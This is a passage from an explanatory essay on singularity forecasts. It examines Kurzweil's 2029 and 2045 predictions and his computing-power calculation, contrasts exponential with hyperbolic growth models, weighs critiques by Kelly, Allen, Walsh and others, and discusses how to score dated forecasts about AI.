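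His expectations for that date have been less consistent. In 2005 he held that passing the Turing test would show intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. In 2024 he added that a computer would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since solving any maths problem instantly would give it away. By then, he argued, AI would be "far beyond the best humans in most fields". *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes an even broader version, in which AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. Taken literally, that includes physical work such as laying bricks, which a typed conversation can't test.

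Both versions require more than an average person's abilities, so AI could reach human level, or even pass a Turing test, without doing everything Kurzweil has said it will do by 2029.

### The merger and 2045

In the questions and answers that accompany his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes human-level machines, tiny robots in people's bodies and brains, and an "intimate merger" between people and their technology. He calls this "just the precursor" to the Singularity. He predicts that machines will then redesign themselves in faster and faster cycles, and that the Singularity will come when people who haven't enhanced their brains can no longer follow the pace of progress.

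Those cycles are an intelligence explosion, much as Good described it. Kurzweil therefore accepts most of what Ana believes and adds that people will advance along with the machines.

In 2005 Kurzweil expected people to add machine intelligence to their brains with the help of nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell. Billions of these would travel through the small blood vessels of the brain and communicate with its neurons. After that, the machine part of a person's mind would double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same. Even if the machine part began with one per cent of the biological part's power, it would overtake the biological part in seven years and be more than a thousand times as powerful ten years later. Kurzweil expected the machine part to predominate in the 2030s.

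Kurzweil wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". If any successor counts as human, no successor can overtake humanity, so he doesn't describe the Singularity as AI overtaking humanity. Ana does not automatically count successors as human.

By 2024 Kurzweil expected a different method: during the 2030s, people would connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. Layers of simulated neurons there would extend the real ones, so AI would become part of people instead of competing with them. Superhuman AI would come first and help engineers build the connection.

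Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity has shifted too. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) defined it as technological change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history. He expected people to become vastly smarter by merging with their technology, but he defined the Singularity by the speed of change. The 2005 book used a similar definition, although it also called the Singularity the "culmination" of the merger. In the 2024 book, he uses the word to mean merging with AI and gaining millions of times our natural computing power.

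Whether Ben is right could depend on which definition is used. Suppose that in 2045 AI runs the world's laboratories and makes a century of progress every year, but nobody has connected a brain to it. The Singularity would have arrived by the 2001 definition but not by the 2024 one. Ana's prediction would be true either way, provided that AI did much of the work of improving itself.

### A billion times what?

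Kurzweil usually attaches a number to 2045. For years it was a billion, though the billion doesn't always describe the same thing, and in 2024 it became "many millions". *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, also used a billion.

| Source | What grows by 2045 | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The machine intelligence that people create in that one year, compared with all human intelligence in 2005 | A billion times |
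| IEET, 2011 | The intelligence of "our human machine civilization" | A billion times |
| Futurism | "Our effective intelligence", through merging with AI | A billion times |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Our minds, compared with what biology gave us | "Many millions-fold" |

The 2005 version compares one year's new machines with all human brains combined, so it could come true even if nobody merged with machines. The version in Futurism is that people will merge with machines and become a billion times more intelligent. The 2005 version would lead to this only if everyone merged, shared all the new machines equally, and used them only to enlarge their own minds. A computer that manages a warehouse, for example, adds to the total but doesn't enlarge anyone's mind.

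The 2005 and 2024 figures measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But if we read both as estimates of how much more intelligent we will be in 2045, the forecast shrank, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, while the date did not change.

All four versions also use computing power as a stand-in for intelligence, which is the step Thorstad disputes. Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that neither brain size nor computer capacity determines intelligence on its own, and called them "enabling factors", but he calculates the date from these factors alone.

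### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a group that researches the future of AI, reconstructs the 2005 argument for 2045. It counts computations per second, and goes roughly as follows:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. This allows 10¹⁶ for each brain and rounds the population up to ten billion.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second.
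3. The world will by then spend $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. So each year's new machines will perform 10²⁶ computations per second, the same as all human brains.
4. Kurzweil doesn't count this as the Singularity, because it isn't yet a profound enough expansion of our intelligence.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, so a single $1,000 machine will match all human brains. At the same level of spending, each year's new machines will perform 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.
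6. That will be a profound and disruptive transformation, so the Singularity comes in 2045.

Kurzweil estimated the computing power of one brain by scaling up from small parts. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated how much computation it would take to do the retina's work. Multiplying that by how many times heavier the whole brain is than the retina gives about 10¹⁴ computations per second. Extending a simulation of a small piece of the cerebellum to every neuron in the brain gives about 10¹⁵. Kurzweil chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

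If a brain needed a thousand times this much computation, ten more doublings in computing power would make up the difference, and Kurzweil thought this would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. His answer is reasonable as long as doublings come quickly, and the date depends much more on that assumption than on the estimate of the brain's computation.

### How fast computing has to improve

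Between steps 2 and 5, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows a billionfold, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, which takes 30 doublings. If the early 2030s means 2031, those doublings have to happen within 14 years, or one every 5.6 months.

In 2005 Kurzweil said that computing power was doubling about every year. At that rate, he said, it would increase a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty.

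| Time for each doubling | Time for 30 doublings | Singularity, starting from 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 months (what the 2045 date needs) | 14 years | 2045 |
| 12 months (Kurzweil's figure in 2005) | 30 years | 2061 |
| 16 months (Kurzweil's figure in 2024) | 40 years | 2071 |
| 24 months (the usual version of Moore's law) | 60 years | 2091 |

The first two rows differ because Kurzweil expected the doubling time itself to shrink. In 2001, he said that the computing speed a fixed sum could buy had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and was by then doubling every year. He reasoned that as computers became more useful for their price, people would put more resources into improving them. For the same reason, in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he expected a billionfold improvement in 25 years instead of 30.

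If the doubling time took about forty years to fall from two years to one, it might fall to six months by the mid-2040s. That would allow about 25 doublings between 2031 and 2045, and the last five needed would take another two or three years. So 2045 is close to the date Kurzweil's assumptions imply, but only if the doubling time keeps falling.

Kurzweil's later figures suggest that the doubling time has not kept shrinking. In 2024 he reported that a dollar, after inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the 2005 book came out. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. His 2024 book gives the same doubling time. Doubling every year would have produced a 262,000-fold increase, and a shrinking doubling time would have produced more. The two books may measure computing power differently, but Kurzweil offered the increase as evidence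 that the world was on schedule, so he had no reason to understate it.

According to the same book, a dollar now buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing power as it did in 1959, which works out to one doubling every 19 months. Exponential growth has therefore continued for more than sixty years, as Kurzweil said it would, and recently it has been slightly faster than average. But for his calculation to give 2045, growth would have to become almost three times as fast in 2031 and stay that fast for 14 years.

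Changing the other inputs isn't enough to reach the billionfold mark in 2045. The calculation holds spending at $1 trillion a year, which may be too low. But if computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months, spending ten times as much would bring the Singularity forward by only four and a half years. To reach the mark in 2045 through spending alone, the world would have to spend several thousand times the size of its present economy every year.

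A higher starting point helps more. Kurzweil allowed that specialized chips and the spare capacity of idle computers might make each year's production in the early 2030s a thousand times higher than in step 3. That leaves 20 doublings, which at 16 months each would still take until about 2058.

Kurzweil's more modest forecast from 2024 fits the slower trend quite well. He expected the machine part of our minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the two first join in the 2030s, and millions of times by 2045. Going from thousands to millions takes ten doublings, or just over 13 years at the current pace. If people connected their brains to the cloud in 2032, computing power could therefore grow fast enough to reach that ratio by 2045, but it is doubtful that they will be able to make the connection in 2032.

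### The choice of a billion

AI Impacts' main objection would apply even if computing power doubled every 5.6 months. It doesn't see why the Singularity should happen when a year's new machines are a billion times as powerful as all human brains. It is unclear why the early 2030s wouldn't already be disruptive, when each year's new machines would equal all human brains in computing power. The billionfold figure might make sense as an upper bound, by which time something disruptive ought to have happened.

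The date depends heavily on the choice of threshold. At the growth rate Kurzweil's calculation requires, each year's new machines would match all human brains combined in 2031, exceed them a thousandfold in late 2035 and a millionfold in 2040, and reach a billionfold in 2045. He could have chosen any of those years. He rejected the first because he thought intelligence wouldn't yet have expanded profoundly enough, but that doesn't explain why a thousandfold or a millionfold expansion would also fall short.

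Ana's argument depends on how good AI is at improving AI, so she doesn't need a threshold of this kind. An intelligence explosion could begin well before machines match all human brains, or long afterwards if nobody knows how to program them.

AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares the machines built in one year with all existing human brains. A fairer comparison would count all the machines in use, including older ones. AI Impacts considers the difference minor, and the arithmetic supports that. If production doubles every year, all the machines ever built amount to only about twice the latest year's production, so correcting the comparison would bring the Singularity forward by about a year.

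Another gap in the argument is the claim that machine intelligence will be better than ours because machines are more accurate and can always run at full capacity. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages doesn't make a machine better overall. A calculator has both advantages, but it isn't more intelligent than a person.

### Where the software was supposed to come from

The calculation is about hardware, and fast hardware isn't intelligent without the right software. Kurzweil acknowledged this in his 2005 book, where AI Impacts quotes him as writing that computational capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that understanding the software of intelligence is "even more critical".

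Kurzweil expected to get that software from the brain. Neuroscientists would scan it in more and more detail, work out what each region does, and turn the results into programs. In 2005 he said that the resolution of brain scanning was roughly doubling every year, and that researchers already had mathematical models of a couple of dozen regions. One was the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and called that estimate conservative.

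Kurzweil has also given a later date, 2029. In More and Kurzweil, More doubted that powerful enough hardware would immediately lead to superhuman intelligence, and Kurzweil replied that it was conservative to expect researchers to have fully reverse-engineered the brain by 2029. He gave the same date in Big Think and said he had been "quite consistent" about it.

AI Impacts objects that this shows only that the software will develop quickly in some sense. Kurzweil doesn't compare its progress with that of hardware or measure it in years, so nobody can tell whether it will be ready in time. He gives measurements only for scanners and databases. Doubling a scanner's resolution produces more data, but doesn't necessarily double what neuroscientists understand. By his own count in 2005, neuroscientists had modelled a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred, and he gave no reason to think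 the rest would be as easy. AI Impacts sees the speed of this research as a key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators, and thinks settling it would take better measures of progress in neuroscience.

AI companies have since developed their software differently. They train artificial neural networks to predict enormous amounts of text, then train the resulting large language models further to follow instructions and solve problems. The brain loosely inspired these networks, but nobody had to reverse-engineer it to build the models, not even the one that now leads part of Anthropic's research.

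In his 2024 book, Kurzweil presents GPT-4 and Gemini, two large language models, as encouraging steps towards general intelligence. He also writes that a key advantage of neural networks is that they let people solve problems "without understanding them". In 2005, by contrast, he considered understanding critical, and his forecast relied on decades of neuroscience to provide it.

This change makes the 2029 forecast easier to defend, because it no longer depends on a complete model of the brain, but it gives less support to his method. If AI does reach human level by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but wrong about where the software would come from, so his success will be little evidence of whether his reasoning works for 2045.

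It also creates a problem for the merger. In the 2005 plan, the same research would have produced human-level AI and a detailed understanding of the brain, so engineers would have understood much of what they were connecting to computers. Language models have provided the AI without that understanding. In 2024, Kurzweil answered that superhuman AI would help engineer the connection. If so, his Singularity can't happen until AI has surpassed people, and then only if it can solve problems in neuroscience and surgery that people haven't. People would also have to agree to the procedure, and Kurzweil noted in 2005 that some had already said they wished to remain "unenhanced".

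## Whether exponential growth implies a singularity

Kurzweil's calculation extends one trend, the growth in how much computing power a fixed sum buys. His confidence that the trend will continue comes from a much broader claim, the law of accelerating returns, which covers all technology and biological evolution. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, describes the singularity as exponential growth taken to its logical conclusion. Nordmann thinks this whole account is wrong, but even if the growth is real, a singularity might not follow from it.

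### The law of accelerating returns

According to Kurzweil, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies tools for the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design better ones. He adds that success attracts money.

In Kurzweil's simple model, computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both therefore grow exponentially. He then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. He calls this double exponential growth.

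Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off. When one levels off, a new one takes over and overall growth continues. He counts five such methods in computing since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow.

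Kurzweil's best evidence that a successor will always turn up is the four past handovers from one computing method to the next, which is a small sample. The model doesn't include separate methods, so it can't show that the next one will arrive on time. The law of accelerating returns also fits poorly outside computing. By Thorstad's figures, drug research became far less productive over half a century, even though its tools improved enormously.

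### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known illustration of the law is that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes the rate doubles every decade. If each decade's final rate applies to the whole decade, the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240. The total is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years.

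Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade overstates the total, which is about 14,800 years of progress if the rate rises smoothly. Either way, if the assumed growth in the rate is right, the century brings well over a hundred times as much progress as 100 years at the initial rate would.

The assumption is harder to check, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress. Kurzweil used lists of major turning points, from the first cells to the computer, and measured how the gaps between them shrank. Sandberg reports that Theodore Modis, who had collected the turning points, fitted an S-curve to them and concluded that the growth of complexity was about half complete. Kurzweil replotted the same data and found a rate that doubles every decade. Sandberg also warns that recent events seem more dramatic and are better recorded, which would make the gaps appear to shrink even if they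 didn't.

In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil wrote that the 20th century achieved about as much progress as 20 years at the rate of 2000. He expected the same amount of progress to take only 14 years the next time, and only seven the time after that. The historian Michael Bess kept halving the interval in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books. After fifteen steps, less than 28 years from the start, the world would repeat the 20th century's progress every eight hours. Bess took this to show that projecting exponential trends indefinitely leads to absurd results.

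But exponential growth doesn't keep halving the intervals. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 calendar years. The intervals keep shrinking, but more and more slowly, and in 2100 a block would still take a week. Bess's halving intervals add up to 28 years, so infinite progress would arrive by 2028. Kurzweil's two figures, 14 and seven, roughly fit both patterns.

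### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size. If it starts at x0 and grows at a rate r, then after a time t it has reached

x = x0·e^(rt)

A quantity that grows exponentially at rate r is finite at every date, however large r is. It grows by the same factor in every ten-year period, so graphs of any two such periods look identical apart from the numbers on the axes.

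Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises with the quantity itself:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+a), with a above 0

Here k sets the initial pace, and a measures how strongly size feeds back into the growth rate. In this case x becomes infinite at a finite time, t = 1/(a·k·x0^a). Each quantity in the table starts at 1 with k = 0.02, so all three initially grow at 2 per cent a year.

| Feedback | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 49 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
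|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 (exponential) | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.66 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| a = 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 3.84 | 4 | Infinite |
| a = 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 50 | Infinite | No value |

After ten years the largest is about 2 per cent ahead of the smallest, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. Forty years later one of them is infinite, while another has not yet tripled.

If a is negative, each improvement makes the next one harder to get. With a = −0.5, the quantity takes a hundred years to quadruple. It grows more slowly than an exponential, but without limit.

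Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which never produces a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil is among them, and he wrote in his 2001 essay that growth rates at the Singularity "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

Kurzweil's model still comes close to producing an infinity. Sandberg notes that Kurzweil assumes spending on computers grows at a steady rate, regardless of what happens to knowledge. If better technology also made the world richer, and so raised that spending, the model would become infinite at a finite date. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil argued against stronger feedback of this kind, saying that when the internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people but its value to each rises only logarithmically.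 With feedback that weak, growth is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date.

Some economists reject any model that reaches infinity. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, because a model can describe growth accurately for a long time and then stop applying. World population fitted a hyperbola well until about 1970, but has grown more slowly than the curve since then. The curve reaches infinity at a particular date, which meant only that something had to change before then.

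### The speed explosion

Chalmers's example of infinitely many generations in four years has older sources. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the opening steps of Yudkowsky's version, which starts with computing speed doubling every two years, then refines this to every two years of work, and finally to every two years of work as the researchers experience them. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, each doubling halves the wait for the next, so the total wait of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... years never exceeds four.

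Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had modeled a similar loop, which Sandberg sets out. Spending buys computing power, which adds artificial researchers, who shorten the time that computing power takes to double. If the doubling time starts at four years, and spending at first adds artificial researchers fast enough to match the whole human research community in a year, the model reaches infinity in less than five years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes a little over 21 years.

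The model measures time from when machines reach near-human ability, so it gives the length of the explosion but not its date. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) bases the date on separate guesses about research milestones, which put general AI between about 2022 and 2076.

Physical limits rule out infinite speed but hardly change the timetable. If computers could become only a thousand times faster than at the start, Yudkowsky's researchers would reach that limit after ten doublings, about a day and a half before the four years were up.

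A step that never gets faster matters much more. If every new generation also has to spend six months in a chip factory, ten doublings take about nine years. After that, a doubling arrives roughly every six months no matter how fast the designers think, so the speed explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth.

Exponential growth can't last forever either. Sandberg points out that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, and an exponential eventually outgrows any cube. Matter can also hold only a limited amount of information, about 10⁴³ bits for a one-kilogram object a metre in radius. A one-terabyte drive holds about 10¹³ bits. If the capacity of such an object doubled every year, it would reach the limit in about a century. Kurzweil accepts these limits and expects them to matter within a couple of centuries,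 long after his Singularity.

### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, so it has no point at which a singularity could happen. On an ordinary graph, exponential growth seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge, wherever the graph ends. If something doubles every year, the last three years always account for about seven-eighths of the total rise. Extending the graph by ten years makes the part that looked vertical almost flat. Someone who drew the graph in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was about to happen.

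Kelly also criticized a chart in which Kurzweil plotted the shrinking gaps between major events in the history of life and technology. The points lie close to a straight line and stop some decades before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, it implied that the singularity was already happening.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid" because both axes are logarithmic. He is right that nobody can forecast from the chart, since it counts time backwards from the present and can't show future dates. But that means it can't support his 2045 forecast either, and Kurzweil said it was only meant to show that there had been acceleration.

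Kurzweil replied to the main objection that the "singularity" in his title refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinite density. Density at the horizon is finite, but it is hard to see past the horizon. He agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity "is not a discrete event", but argued that smooth growth can still have explosive effects. When the network that preceded the internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later, the internet grew from 10 million to 80 million on a curve of the same shape, and that growth changed the world.

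The reply answers the objection about infinity, and Kelly was wrong to conclude that the whole idea is "meaningless". An exponential curve has no special point, but it can cross a fixed threshold, and human ability might be one. For example, 80 million computers mattered more than 80,000 because the number of people had stayed roughly the same.

The shape of the curve no longer supports Kurzweil's argument. In 2001 he had described the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but an exponential has no such phase. He now needs a separate reason to think that crossing a particular threshold will transform the world, and AI Impacts complained that he gives little reason for choosing a billionfold increase.

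Crossing a threshold, such as human-level intelligence, doesn't require exponential growth. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year. Machines start far below us, pass through the narrow human range and keep improving. People would probably be surprised, because they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it.

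### When trends level off

Gordon Moore said in a 2005 interview that his own law couldn't continue indefinitely because of "the nature of exponentials", according to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010). Modis goes further in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, arguing that there are no real exponentials, only S-curves that people haven't yet seen the end of.

Exponential growth and S-curve growth are hard to tell apart early on. If a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, and an exponential both start at 1 per cent of the logistic's ceiling with the same growth rate, the logistic will have reached 9 per cent of the ceiling when the exponential reaches 10 per cent, but will be only halfway to the ceiling when the exponential reaches it.

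Kurzweil already allows for progress in a single method to follow an S-curve and level off, so the end of Moore's law doesn't refute him. The dispute is about whether progress across successive methods also has a ceiling, and the early part of a curve can't settle that. A ceiling wouldn't rule out a singularity either, because if it is far above human ability, machines could surpass humans long before growth levels off.

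### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted in 2011 that a singularity might happen one day, but argued it was a very long way off. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get that software by understanding the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these approaches was likely to succeed by 2045.

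Allen and Greaves's main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress, and the more complicated their theories become. In their article, which is excerpted in *Existential risk from AI*, Allen and Greaves add that science advances irregularly, through breakthroughs that "don't arrive when predicted". In the growth equation, the brake makes *a* negative.

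Kurzweil had already addressed the point about irregularity in his 2001 essay. He called every point on his curves "an intense human drama" of innovation and competition, but held that these chaotic processes add up to smooth trends. This has held up well for the price of computing power but is harder to assess for brain science. Allen's claims are only qualitative, as AI Impacts notes, and testing them would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

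In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and appeared not to have read his book. His answer to the brake, both in the book and to Kelly, was that the brain's design is far simpler than the brain itself. He argued that the genome, which contains the design, compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes, and that the brain looks so complicated because it repeats simple patterns an enormous number of times.

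This limits how much there is to discover, but not how long the discovery will take. The rules of Go fit on a page, but people spent thousands of years learning to play it well. The genome also doesn't fully describe an adult's intelligence, which takes years of experience to develop.

Later progress in AI has counted against both sides. Allen and Greaves wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". AI companies have since got far without that understanding, which wasn't Kurzweil's plan either. The brake on neuroscience may be as strong as Allen and Greaves thought, but AI developers have avoided it. A similar brake could still slow AI research, which is one of Thorstad's objections.

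### From cheaper computing to greater ability

Exponential growth in computing power leads to a singularity only if the extra power makes machines much more capable. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes a faster computer that took longer to do the same task. Indexing the files on his old computer took about an hour. His new laptop was far faster in every way, but indexing took all night, partly because programs and files had grown too.

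Even with well-written software, exponential growth in computer speed can produce slower growth in what the software can do. Suppose a planner has to check every possible combination of a set of projects. Each extra project doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a billion times as fast can handle only about 30 more projects in the same time. Walsh argues more generally that exponential improvements cannot overcome some kinds of difficulty, though he adds that AI often gets by with shortcuts that work well enough.

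Walsh also borrows Vinge's image of a dog that thinks faster but still can't play chess. The image is less persuasive than it was in 2016, because developers have used much of the extra computing power to train larger models on more data, which has given those models abilities that smaller ones lacked. But the gain came from learning methods that happened to improve with scale, and cheaper chips didn't guarantee that anyone would find them.

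### Fitting a curve to AI

People who look for a singularity in data first have to choose a type of curve, and that choice can affect the result more than the data do. Kurzweil's 2001 formula, fitted to 20th-century machines, puts the computing speed that $1,000 buys at 10⁻⁵ calculations per second in 1900 and about 10⁹·⁴ in 2000. The doubling time in his formula shortens, so $1,000 buys as much computing speed as all human brains combined by about 2049. A curve through the same two points with a constant doubling time reaches that level in about 2117.

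The data available in 2001 favoured faster-than-exponential growth, since doubling times had been falling. But by Kurzweil's formula, computing power should now be doubling about every 11 months, and the doubling time he gave in 2024 was 16 months.

Different curves can also fit economic history. Sandberg describes work by the economist Robin Hanson, who found that a few long periods of steady exponential growth fit the world economy over two million years better than one hyperbola does. The economy doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. If the growth rate jumped again by a similar factor, the economy would double every one or two weeks. On Hanson's reading, the growth rate is steady between jumps, so a lack of acceleration now would not be evidence against a later jump.

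The most literal attempt to date the singularity in this way is Cam Pedersen's half-joking blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026). Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each of five measures of AI progress: scores on a test of general knowledge, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

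When Pedersen fitted all five measures together, the best-fitting date for infinity was always the latest one the search allowed, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the very distant future is nearly a straight line. When he fitted each measure separately, only the count of papers curved towards a definite date, a Tuesday in 2034. He later corrected three of the test scores, which did not change the date. He concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate, while people's excitement about them is growing at an accelerating rate.

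Pedersen's joke is a good one, but his conclusion also depends on his choices. A test score can't go above 100 per cent, so it can't follow a hyperbola for long. He took the logarithm of text per dollar before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, not a constant rate of improvement. The share of code had only two data points, which a hyperbola can fit perfectly.

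A different problem with the papers is that Pedersen compared hyperbolas only with straight lines, so a series that was growing exponentially could also have produced a date for a singularity. A hyperbola that matches the height, slope and curvature of an exponential with growth rate r at a given moment becomes infinite 2/r years later. For something that doubles every year, this is just under three years away. Someone who repeats the calculation in ten years will again find infinity just under three years away, which is an example of Kelly's receding singularity.

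Better measures don't remove the ambiguity. Suppose METR's figure for the length of the tasks that AI can complete stands at 16 hours. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 28 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, it will reach 2,048 hours in 21 months and become infinite in 40. After two doublings, the two forecasts are less than two weeks apart.

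Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, explains why today's growth may be a poor guide to future growth, even with perfect data. In his model, AI improves at a percentage rate that depends on the intelligence of its designer. While humans design AI, that intelligence is fixed and growth is exponential. Once AI designs itself, each improvement also makes the designer more intelligent, and growth can become hyperbolic. If AI starts at a hundredth of human ability and doubles every 18 months, it reaches human level after ten years, and its ability in the model becomes infinite about two years later.

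But if a designer's intelligence affects the rate only logarithmically, the model never becomes infinite, though its first ten years can look exactly like those of a model that does. Very different futures can therefore follow the same exponential trend before the handover. Kendiukhov hopes the handover will be gradual, so that a change in the growth rate gives some warning. A trend in chip prices can't provide this kind of warning, but METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research can.

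### What the small-s view needs instead

Suppose that the price of computing power keeps halving every 16 months until 2080, and that solar panels, gene sequencing and data storage improve as steadily. But AI stalls a little below human level because nobody can find better learning methods, and people use the extra computing power for films and weather forecasts. Every exponential trend that Ben cites would have continued without leading to superintelligence.

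Suppose that chips stop getting cheaper next year and most other technology stagnates, but AI systems keep finding better ways to train AI on existing chips, though at a slowing pace, until AI is far more capable than we are. Ana would then be right even though the law of accelerating returns would be false.

Ana's argument depends on a feedback loop in the design of AI. Kelly also doubted this, and that doubt threatens her argument more than his point about graphs does. He distinguished minds that can't make another mind, minds that can make one only about as good as themselves, and minds that can make one good enough to improve on itself again. We assume our minds are the last kind, but a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant and still can't build anything more intelligent than itself.

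Walsh argues that a machine can be good at a task without being good at improving the way it learns. In 2016 he expected machines to surpass us within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth improbable. He noted that progress in recognizing speech and images hadn't helped learning algorithms to improve themselves. That observation is out of date, because AI now helps to improve AI, but nobody has shown that this will continue for many generations.

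Kurzweil relies on the same loop. In his 2001 essay, he asks how progress could keep accelerating once people can no longer keep up, and answers with Good's argument rather than the trend. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, and says they would invent technology to make themselves more intelligent still. This argument doesn't depend on technology having followed an exponential curve.

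## Dated forecasts and how they have fared

Good's argument gives Ana and Ben a reason to expect an intelligence explosion, but not a date for it. To name a year, Ben also needs evidence about speed, such as how much work remains and how quickly people and machines are doing it. Naming a year has the advantage that people can check his claim by a known date, which they can't do with Ana's.

### How to score a forecast

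The simplest dated forecast names a single year. Anyone can check it and measure its error in years. A forecast that names a range is right if the event falls anywhere inside it, so forecasters can lower their risk of being wrong by widening the range. For example, a forecast that superintelligence will arrive some time between 2030 and 3000 is safe, but the range is too wide to be useful.

A probability distribution spreads the chances over many years, for example 10 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 80 per cent by 2100. One outcome can't prove such a forecast wrong, because unlikely things happen. A common way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't,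 while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

A singularity would presumably happen only once, so nobody can build a track record at predicting singularities, and a Brier score for a single event means little. The best substitutes are a forecaster's record on other questions and forecasts of smaller events that can be checked sooner.

### The early dates

Most of the people who shaped the idea of a singularity also named dates, and so did some of the sceptics.

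| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by the end of 2000 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | The singularity | 2021 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 |
| Aaronson | 2008 | Human-level AI | Many centuries or millennia away |
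| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI | Surprised if before 2040, but more likely than not by 2100 |

The dates Good and Yudkowsky gave have passed without the predicted event. Yudkowsky later disowned the essay in which he gave 2021, but he kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, which had never depended on that date.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Good's forecast as falsified. That is too harsh, because Good said only that the machine was "more probable than not". If he meant 51 per cent, his Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50 per cent. Other forecasts on the list were made without such a hedge. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the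 general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

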